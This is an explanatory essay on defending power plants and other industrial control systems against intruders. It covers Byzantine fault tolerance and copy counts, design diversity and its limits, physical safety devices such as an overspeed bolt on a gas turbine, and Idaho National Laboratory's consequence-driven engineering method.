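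Suppose three computers must agree whether to open a circuit breaker, and one is hostile. The honest ones must act on two votes rather than wait for all three, because the hostile one may never vote. The hostile computer can vote "open" with one honest computer and "close" with the other, so the two act on opposite decisions.

With four computers, each decision can require three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two members. If at most one computer is hostile, at least one honest computer belongs to both groups, and it will not vote for two opposite decisions. In general, a system needs 3f + 1 copies to survive f hostile ones, so it needs seven to survive two. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982, after a story about generals who have to agree on a plan although some are traitors. A system needs fewer copies if messages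 always arrive on time and nobody can forge a signature, but a control centre under attack may not be able to rely on that.

An intruder with enough time may take over a second copy. To prevent this, engineers can regularly take each copy out of service and restore it from clean software. But the system must then work with one copy absent and another possibly hostile. One additional computer is not enough:

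| Copies | Hostile | Being restored | Votes the system can count on | Smallest overlap between two voting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With five copies, the only member that two voting groups share might be the hostile one. With six, the groups again share two members. The general rule is 3f + 2k + 1 copies, where k is the number being restored at one time.

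The owner therefore pays for six computers to do the work of one, and every decision takes longer because the copies have to exchange messages. The method also protects only the part of the system that has copies. If the system has only one sensor and its reading is false, six computers that are working correctly will agree on the wrong answer. They will also carry out commands from an intruder who signs in with an operator's stolen password, as the attackers did in Ukraine in 2015.

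### Why the copies must differ

Identical copies defeat the purpose of this design, because one exploit would work on all six and the rule allows only one to be hostile. Donnelly and colleagues therefore advise designers to avoid identical redundancy against intelligent attackers and to look for real differences in how the parts work.

Such differences are hard to achieve. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students, working separately, had written from the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Separate programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Their programs will also share any mistake in the specification, much as CrowdStrike's file and the program that checked it relied on the same wrong definition.

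A small overlap in the copies' vulnerabilities can undo much of the benefit of making them different. Suppose an attacker controls one of four copies, and the same exploit has an independent 10 per cent chance of working on each of the others. The chance that it works on at least one more, which is enough to defeat the system, is about 27 per cent. If the designers reduce the chance for each copy to 1 per cent, the chance of defeat falls to about 3 per cent.

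A cheaper method is to use a compiler to arrange each copy of a program differently in memory. An exploit that depends on the exact position of some data will then probably crash the other copies instead of taking them over. This works against many buffer overflows, but it doesn't protect against stolen passwords or errors in the program's logic. Using different programs protects against more kinds of mistake, but the owner has to buy, test and patch each one. AI may also make diversity less effective, because it could make it easier to find a separate exploit for every version.

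### Limits that no computer can override

A physical device can protect equipment even after an intruder has taken over every computer. Stuart Madnick, Shaharyar Khan and James Kirtley of MIT studied a 20-megawatt gas turbine whose owner had removed such a device, according to the MIT Energy Initiative. Older versions of the turbine's control system had a mechanical bolt that acted when the turbine spun too fast, but a newer version left this protection entirely to software.

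An attacker could therefore disable the protection software and hold the fuel valve open. If the turbine then suddenly disconnected from the grid, it would lose its load, speed up past its design limit and break apart, endangering anyone nearby. An ordinary fault could cause the disconnection, so the attacker would not have to.

But the bolt needed regular maintenance, and testing it stressed the turbine so much that the turbine sometimes failed. Removing the bolt was therefore reasonable for anyone who considered only accidents. The MIT researchers suggest bringing it back or using a standalone electronic device as a last line of defence.

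Sometimes the best protection is equipment with fewer functions. Motors vibrate violently at certain speeds, which the electronic drives that control them normally skip. But an attacker can read these speeds from some drives over the network, then order the drives to run the motor at one of them. In a laboratory, another MIT researcher changed a few lines of a drive's code and made some of its components explode. A simpler drive would remove some of these dangers, but the plant would lose flexibility and perhaps use more energy.

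Older instruments can also let operators monitor a plant when its computers fail. In 2003, while the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was shut down, the Slammer worm affected computers that displayed information about the plant and disabled one of them for hours. The older analogue instruments still worked, so Perrow was probably too pessimistic in believing that there could have been a nuclear disaster if the reactor had been running.

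Physical devices can also fail. A relief valve may rust shut, and one that opens correctly may release toxic gas. Physical devices are valuable mainly because they fail for different reasons than the software does, so a single exploit cannot disable both.

### Starting with the worst outcome

No company can afford to protect everything this way. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering to help owners choose what to protect. The owner first identifies the few events that would do intolerable damage, such as the loss of several large transformers. Engineers then work out which equipment and people could cause each event, and plan the attack as an opponent would. They then change the plant so that the attack would fail even if an intruder got in, for example by adding a mechanical limit or removing a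 remote connection.

With this approach, the owner ranks events by their consequences and doesn't have to estimate how often somebody will attack. But an owner who ignores likelihood may spend heavily to prevent something that would never happen, and the team may fail to imagine an event that does. The work also takes time from engineers who know the plant well, and a small water utility may have no such engineers to spare.

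Evidence that the method works is limited. The laboratory has tried it with electricity companies, including Florida Power & Light, but no public study appears to compare damage at plants that used it with damage at similar plants that did not. Such a study would be difficult because severe attacks are rare. The MIT turbine analysis used a related method, which also starts from the worst losses, and found a danger that the owner could correct. This shows that the approach can find serious weaknesses, but not how many disasters it prevents.

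Some events will get past every protection, so the length of the interruption matters too. Bailey says the Bank of England is considering two measures for the most important financial systems: the ability to rebuild a system from bare machines in an isolated environment, and a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service while the main system is down. Both would cost money every year and might never be used. The stand-in would also need software different enough from the main system's that the same attack wouldn't disable both.
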